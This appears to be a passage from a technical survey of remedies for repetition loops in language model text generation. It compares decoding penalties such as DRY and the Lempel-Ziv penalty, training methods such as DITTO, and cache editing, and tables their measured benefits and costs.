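With top-p at 0.9, a loop token with odds of at least 9 to 1 locks the step, meaning it is always chosen. A penalty of 2 divides a token's odds by e², or about 7.4, if its rivals are unpenalised. The token then needs original odds of at least 66.5 to 1, a probability of 0.985, to lock the step. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 0.9945. Probabilities in an established loop often exceed both values, so a bounded penalty can delay a lock without preventing it.

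A frequency penalty keeps growing with each repetition only if the program counts occurrences over the whole text. By default, llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens. A token that occurs once in a 20-token loop appears at most four times in that window, so with a setting of 0.5, its frequency penalty never exceeds 2.

In Chen and Wang's test with up to 200 copies, a presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% of the spans locked in ten of the eleven models. The 64-token frequency penalty left 56% to 99% locked. When the frequency penalty covered the whole context, no span was still locked at the end, although one model had locked spans as late as the 86th copy.

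The penalty that provides this guarantee also suppresses tokens that the text needs to repeat. In a long table, a frequency penalty of 0.1 lowers the comma's logit by 20 once the text contains 200 commas. When Chen and Wang used this setting for structured output, Llama-3.1-8B's loops at the token limit fell from 54 to 7, but the average share of requested items it produced also fell, from 66% to 43%.

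Long reasoning has the same problem. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) report in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that QwQ-32B, under a frequency penalty of 0.3, repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then switched to another and repeated that. Raising a multiplicative penalty too far can also cause loops, because the model can no longer use spaces and full stops normally. At a penalty strength of 1.5, a 14-billion-parameter R1 model looped in up to 45.5% of its responses to science questions.

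### DRY: penalising a continuation

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is a repetition penalty that Philipp Weidmann proposed in 2024. The penalty depends on how many of the latest tokens match an earlier stretch of text, so it avoids penalising tokens merely for being common. Several programs for running models locally include DRY, including llama.cpp.

| Length of the match | Penalty on the token that would extend it |
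|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 0.8 |
| 4 tokens | 2.5 |
| 6 tokens | 7.5 |
| 8 tokens | 23 |
| 10 tokens | 70 |

A model can therefore reuse a short phrase with little resistance, but copying a 20-token sentence soon becomes almost impossible.

DRY uses sequence breakers to protect formatting. By default, these are line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. A match can't extend back past a breaker, and DRY never penalises the breakers themselves.

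*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) compared DRY with other methods on three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It measured how often a new token extended a match of at least four tokens with earlier text. This happened at 12.4% of steps without any penalty, 6.5% with DRY, 8.3% with the multiplicative penalty, and 4.3% with repeated 4-grams blocked. Random changes to the logits, made as often as DRY's, had almost no effect.

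This measure counts the same event that DRY penalises, and the texts had at most 256 tokens. The result therefore shows that DRY reduces copying, but not how often it stops a model from looping until it reaches its length limit. When human raters compared DRY with unpenalised text, they preferred DRY for avoiding loops 48% of the time, preferred the unpenalised text 7% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. They also preferred DRY's formatting to that of a multiplicative penalty of 1.15, which some raters complained broke bulleted lists.

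### Why line breaks and quotation marks weaken DRY

The breakers that protect formatting also limit DRY's penalty. Chen and Wang prove that DRY subtracts at most 0.8 × 1.75^(g − 3), where g is the number of tokens in the longest stretch of a loop unit without a breaker. If g is 2 or less, DRY subtracts nothing.

| Longest stretch without a breaker | Largest possible penalty |
|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 0 |
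| 4 tokens | 1.4 |
| 6 tokens | 4.3 |
| 7 tokens | 7.5 |
| 8 tokens | 13.1 |

A JSON record that contains only a name has a quotation mark or colon every token or two, so DRY may not penalise it, however many times the model repeats it. DRY's penalty is bounded for such loops, and loops are most common in structured output.

To test this, Chen and Wang inserted colons into repeated sentences at different intervals. With a colon after every six tokens, 61% of the spans that locked under top-p also locked under DRY. With one after every eight tokens, only 0.2% did. With semicolons, which aren't breakers, none did. When models wrote freely, all 199 loops that occurred with DRY, across six models, had seven or fewer tokens between breakers.

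Removing DRY's breakers isn't a good solution. It eliminated the detected loops in two models but reduced the share of valid JSON from 31% to 18% in Qwen3-4B and from 27% to 11% in Llama-3.1-8B. In tests by Weidmann and colleagues, DRY penalised a token that the format required at 28.4% of steps without breakers and 1.2% with them.

Chen and Wang instead add a second term based on the number of copies, c. A copy is an earlier place where the same 24 tokens led to the same next token, ignoring breakers. If c is at least 2, the term is 0.8 × 3^(c − 2), which gives 0.8 for two copies, 7.2 for four and 64.8 for six. The sampler subtracts the larger of this term and DRY's usual penalty.

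The table compares the results for 1,800 structured responses from five models.

| Setting | Responses with a loop | Loops that reached the token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' settings or similar | 348 | 319 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
| With DRY and the count term | 34 | 0 |
| With the count term alone | 92 | 1 |

The count term takes effect only after several copies, so some loops still begin. In Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, loops that began under the combined penalty ended after a median of five or six copies.

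### DRY's cost in mathematics and copying

Mathematical derivations constantly reuse the same expressions, and DRY discourages this. Chen and Wang measured accuracy, in percentage points, on school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH-500).

| Model and test | Accuracy without a penalty | Change with DRY | Change with the count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | −2.5 | −0.6 |
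| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | −14.2 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | −11.4 | −1.0 |

Qwen3-4B failed 85 MATH-500 problems with DRY that it solved without it. On 58 of them, it ran out of tokens. On another, it correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer.

Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss with the much larger Llama-3-70B, which scored 92.0% on GSM8K with DRY and 92.1% without it. Their version of DRY looked back only 1,024 tokens, compared with 4,096 in Chen and Wang's. Shortening the range to 1,024 recovered 5 points for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, but the model still scored 9.2 points below normal. The remaining difference probably comes from model size and the length and difficulty of the problems. A good GSM8K result for a large model therefore isn't enough reason to leave DRY on for a small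 reasoning model.

Other penalties harmed Llama-3-70B more. With 4-gram blocking, its GSM8K score fell to 81.2%, and with a multiplicative penalty it fell to 88.4%.

DRY also prevents repetition that the user wants. Chen and Wang asked models to repeat sentences, paragraphs, choruses and fixed lines several times. With DRY, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate fell from 95% to 10%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 91% to 12%. Other tasks required an identical note in every record of a table or JSON file. Both models scored zero on these tasks with DRY because they inserted extra spaces into later copies, so the notes no longer matched exactly.

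On a stricter test, using the count term alone restored about half of the copying lost under DRY. Qwen3-4B succeeded in 76 of 160 attempts, compared with 29 under DRY and 126 without a penalty. The count term still penalises long blocks that the user wants repeated, because it can't distinguish them from a loop.

DRY has one advantage over the count term alone, which is that it encourages models to produce new items. In four of the five models, the average share of requested items was 4 to 6.5 percentage points higher with DRY. Chen and Wang recommend combining the two for lists and using the count term alone for reasoning and copying.

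### A penalty based on compression

The Lempel-Ziv penalty uses the same idea as gzip compression. Ginart and colleagues calculate how many bits each candidate token would add if a compressor encoded it after the recent text. They multiply this number by 0.15 and add the result to the token's logit.

In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a token absent from the previous 512 takes about 17 bits to encode, so its logit rises by 2.55. A token last seen 64 positions earlier takes 6 bits, so its logit rises by 0.9. A token that extends a long match can make the code about 1 bit shorter, so its logit falls by 0.15. The effect of a repetition fades as the token's last occurrence becomes more distant.

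Ginart and colleagues tested QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter R1 model on AIME and GPQA, with a limit of 24,000 tokens. Their penalty effectively eliminated loops, even with greedy decoding, without lowering accuracy, and it slowed a 32-billion-parameter model by only 0.03%. The best multiplicative penalty still left looping rates of up to about 4% at low temperatures.

These results are better than DRY's on mathematics, although the two methods have not been compared on the same models. The likely reason is that the penalty is bounded. At these settings, it can change the logit gap between a loop token and a new token by at most about 2.7, so the model can still repeat a correct expression if it gives it a high enough probability. The bound also means that, under greedy decoding, a loop token more than about 15 times as likely as any alternative would still be chosen. The method probably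 works by preventing loops from becoming established, and it might do much worse on a context that already contains a hundred copies of the same text.

Ginart and colleagues expect the LZ penalty to do worse on requests such as writing the letter "a" a hundred times. It also can't detect a loop if the repeated passage is longer than the text it searches.

### Training models to avoid repetition

Retraining changes the probabilities the model assigns, so it needs no penalty at generation time. Ordinary training minimises −log p(x), where x is the correct next token. Unlikelihood training, introduced by Welleck and colleagues, adds −log(1 − p(c)) for each unwanted token c. In the token-level version, the unwanted tokens are those already in the context, except the correct next token. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms), and one with a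 probability of 0.9 adds 2.3. The sequence-level version has the model generate text during training and penalises tokens in repeated n-grams.

DITTO, the method of Xu and colleagues, targets self-reinforcement directly. They take a sentence from the training data, repeat it until it fills the context, and use this loss for each token of each new copy:

loss = −log(1 − |p(n) − λ × p(n − 1)|)

Here p(n) is the token's probability in copy n, and p(n − 1) is its probability in the previous copy, which the training step treats as a fixed number. The loss is zero when the new probability is exactly λ times the old one. With λ = 0.5, a token that had a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after that. If its probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9 in the next copy, the loss is −log(1 − 0.5), or 0.69.

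Half of the training updates use these artificial loops and half use ordinary text. Xu and colleagues compared the methods using greedy decoding and 100-word continuations of Wikipedia articles.

| Training method | Repeated 4-grams | Repeated sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, token level | 28.3% | 7.4% | 26.98 | 0.57 |
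| Unlikelihood, token and sequence level | 7.6% | 0.05% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
| ScaleGrad | 23.0% | 5.24% | 25.84 | 0.74 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.33 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

DITTO removes less repetition than the combined unlikelihood method, but it stays closer to the prompt and is the only method that lowers perplexity. In human comparisons under greedy decoding, raters preferred its text to that of the standard model 84% of the time. But 22% of its 4-grams were repeats, twenty times the rate in human text.

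Sampling makes the differences much smaller. With top-p at 0.9, the standard model repeated 1.4% of its 4-grams and the DITTO model repeated 0.98%, both close to the human rate. Raters still preferred DITTO's output 65% of the time, so it seems to improve more than repetition. These results come from a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, so they don't show how DITTO would affect a current chat model, or whether such a model could still repeat a chorus when asked.

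Contrastive search, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2022, lowers the score of a candidate token if its internal representation is too similar to those of earlier tokens. They paired it with training that pushes the representations of different tokens apart. Contrastive decoding, a separate method, favours tokens to which a large model gives a much higher probability than a small one does. It doesn't reliably prevent loops, and in tests by Weidmann and colleagues it increased copying from 12.4% to 14.5% of steps. One of the three models served as both the large and the small model, which left nothing to contrast, but excluding it changed the result little.

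Removing repetition from the training data would probably have a drawback too, since hiding repeated words made Li and colleagues' GPT-2 noticeably worse at predicting text. The preference training used on Liquid AI's and the Jais models is more selective because it teaches a model to avoid its own loops. It also has the best evidence of working on current reasoning models, but it requires access to the model's parameters and new training for each model.

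### Removing the loop from the cached context

Transformers store information about earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing it at every step. *LoopGuard* detects a loop and removes most of the repeated text from this cache. The user still sees the copies, but the model can no longer attend to the removed ones.

After a detection, the system keeps three parts of the context:

- the beginning, which usually contains the instructions
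- an evenly spaced sample of the older text
- a sample of the recent text without the repeated blocks

It then has to wait before intervening again. If the loop soon returns, the method keeps even less of the recent text. Some existing methods for saving memory instead keep the tokens that receive the most attention, which in a loop are often the repeated ones.

*LoopGuard* reports that this reduced the looping rate by more than 90 percentage points. The tests used greedy decoding and prompts designed to cause loops, such as extracting names from long news articles as JSON. (The paper's test set, LoopBench, is unrelated to the one of the same name in *Circular Reasoning*.) Such a large reduction supports the idea that the copies themselves keep many loops going.

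The method discards ordinary text along with the copies, so the model may miss names in a news article or repeat items it has already listed.

### Which remedies work on which loops?

| Remedy | What it reduces | What can still loop | Main damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative or presence penalty | repeated words, some sentence loops | loops that are already near-certain | JSON and code, with a strong multiplicative penalty |
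| Frequency penalty over the whole text | repeated words and established loops | a series of different repeated tokens | long lists and reasoning |
| n-gram blocking | exact phrases and sentences | reworded sentences | mathematics, required phrases |
| DRY | exact phrases and sentences | short lines and JSON records | mathematics, requested copying |
| Count term alone | established exact loops | the first few copies | requested copying |
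| Lempel-Ziv penalty | exact loops in reasoning | very long units | probably requested copying |
| Unlikelihood training | repeated words and sentences | loops already in the context | relevance to the prompt |
| DITTO | repeated sentences | shorter phrases | little found on older models |
| Cache editing | established loops | a loop that restarts | loss of earlier context |

Penalties that target exact copies can miss paraphrases. When Chen and Wang added the count term to DRY, the share of Qwen3-4B's structured responses with mostly near-identical lines but no exact loop rose from 8.9% to 12.2%. The total share of repetitive responses still fell, from 21.1% to 14.4%, so near-identical lines didn't replace most of the loops.

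Reasoning loops are harder to fix because a model can repeat a failed argument in new words. Weidmann and colleagues state that DRY does not address repetition of meaning. A penalty may prolong a circular argument by removing the exact repetition that would let a detector stop it. Preference training has an advantage here because it can change the choice that begins the loop, such as restating the problem after a failed attempt. The model also needs a way to stop and report that it has no answer when it can't find a better step.
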